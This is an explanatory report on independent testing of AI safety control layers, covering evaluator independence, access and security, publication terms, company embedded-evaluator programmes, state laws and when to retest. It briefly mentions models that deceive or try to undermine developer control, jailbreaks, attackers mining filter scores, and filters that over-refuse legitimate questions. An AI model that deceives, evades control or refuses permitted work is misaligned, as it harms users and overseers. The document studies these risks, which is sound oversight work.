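One study examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. It distinguished control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the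 infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This partly follows from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The weakness is still real for tests of control layers, because a developer that supplies the evaluator's endpoints and free credits can end the work after an unwelcome result.

To reduce such pressure, the contract can guarantee access until the evaluator has finished the planned test and any repeats. Adan and colleagues also note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" that protects good-faith testing.

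Payment creates a similar conflict, because an evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and have companies pay into a fund. An administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them from it for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude.

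Financial independence may not be enough. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that evaluators and company staff often know each other socially and share similar ideas about which risks matter. Including people from outside that circle, such as the teachers or nurses who will use the product, could help with a test of helpfulness. The people proposing these rules also have their own interests. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI, and these organisations would gain business if audits became common.

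The evaluator's right to publish matters as much as the choice of evaluator. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a company could correct problems and dispute findings, a panel of other evaluators would review technical disagreements, and unresolved disputes would stay in the record. For a control layer, the contract can give the developer, say, 30 days to correct factual errors, but no right to block or delay the report after that.

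### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, list seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental leaks and jailbreaks. Google supported the project, whose scope included the concerns of companies that own closed models. Security risks also apply to control layers, because someone who obtained a filter's scores could use them to search for harmful requests that the filter misses.

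The paper recommends giving each evaluator access only to what the work requires and only for a limited time, both of which are standard protections in computer security. For very sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read it at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, although auditors would then need some way to check the summaries.

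Kalkar and colleagues propose secure "data vaults" that restrict copying, and penalties for evaluators who mishandle secrets. A company that objects to a request for information would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral authority would settle any dispute. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much protection would encourage companies to grant access without letting them hide bad results.

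Giving different readers different versions of the report can protect secrets without hiding the outcome. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. For a control layer, the public version can include the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates, the number of prompts and the confidence intervals, since none of these reveals how the layer works. Working jailbreaks can go to the developer alone until it has had time to fix them.

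Testing one layer can take fairly little work. Sending 500 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts to two endpoints, three times each, produces 9,000 answers. An automatic judge can label them all, and people can check 400 of them in 20 hours, at three minutes each. Writing good prompts takes longer. Expert red-teaming can take far more time, and for Anthropic's final 2026 system it took an estimated 1,736 hours.

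Not every layer justifies that expense. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve outside evaluation for uses in which the possible harm is serious enough. In their example, a model screens job applicants and also drafts emails, and only the screening may warrant outside evaluation. A small developer who can't afford expert red-teaming could pay for the paired comparison alone, but should then claim only that the layer works on ordinary harmful requests, not that it withstands determined attackers.

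### What AI companies have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

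Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

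OpenAI announced its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
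- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that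 no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The publication terms are also mixed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

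### What the laws require

US states have started to regulate outside evaluators, but few laws require anyone to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main state laws. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five such organisations, in which a successful evaluation can help a company defend itself in a civil lawsuit.

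Illinois has gone further with SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies they audit. The audits concern catastrophic risks, so they do not have to measure whether a filter refuses legitimate questions. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments of catastrophic risk every six months.

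These audits and the companies' programmes are much broader than a test of one control layer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Such an audit might confirm that a company has a sensible process for approving filters without measuring the effect of any particular one, so a company could pass even if its filter wrongly blocks many chemistry students. A filter could also pass a careful paired test even if the company's security is poor.

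Part of OpenAI's planned work with METR is closer to a test of an added control layer. The two have already stress-tested a system that monitors AI behaviour and have provisionally agreed to another assessment. A monitor is an added safety component, but testing how well it catches bad behaviour doesn't show whether it makes the model less helpful.

Kalkar and colleagues criticise the new laws for concentrating on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. A hospital or bank that adds a filter to a rented model has more ordinary questions, such as how many patients or customers will not get an answer. Its evaluator needs information from the model's developer, as well as from the hospital or bank, to answer them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want laws to require developers to share that information with evaluators of deployed systems.

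### When a new test is necessary

A finding applies only to the configuration tested, because a layer's effect depends on the model, the settings and the requests. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific version, purpose and group of users, and would not automatically extend it to other settings. Brundage and colleagues propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when they no longer hold.

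| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Harm and helpfulness, with and without the layer |
| New threshold, retrained filter or reworded safety prompt | Harm and helpfulness, on new held-out prompts |
| New operator instructions, temperature or tools | Harm and helpfulness in the new setup |
| New languages, topics or groups of users | Harmful and benign requests typical of them |
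| New jailbreak in circulation | Resistance to attack, even if the system is unchanged |

Frequent changes make outside evaluation demanding. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies, so an annual audit could miss several versions. But running a full test after every minor update would often be impractical.

The evaluator can instead keep a small set of secret prompts and rerun them after each update, and also once a month in case the provider has changed the model without notice. Suppose the set has 500 prompts and rerunning them on an unchanged system normally alters 2% of the results, or about ten. If 25 results change after an update, the evaluator should repeat the full test, because the probability of an unchanged system producing at least that many changes is below 1 in 10,000, assuming the prompts are independent. If only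 ten change, the update might still have created a weakness that the 500 prompts don't cover, so the evaluator can't assume that the old finding applies to the new version.
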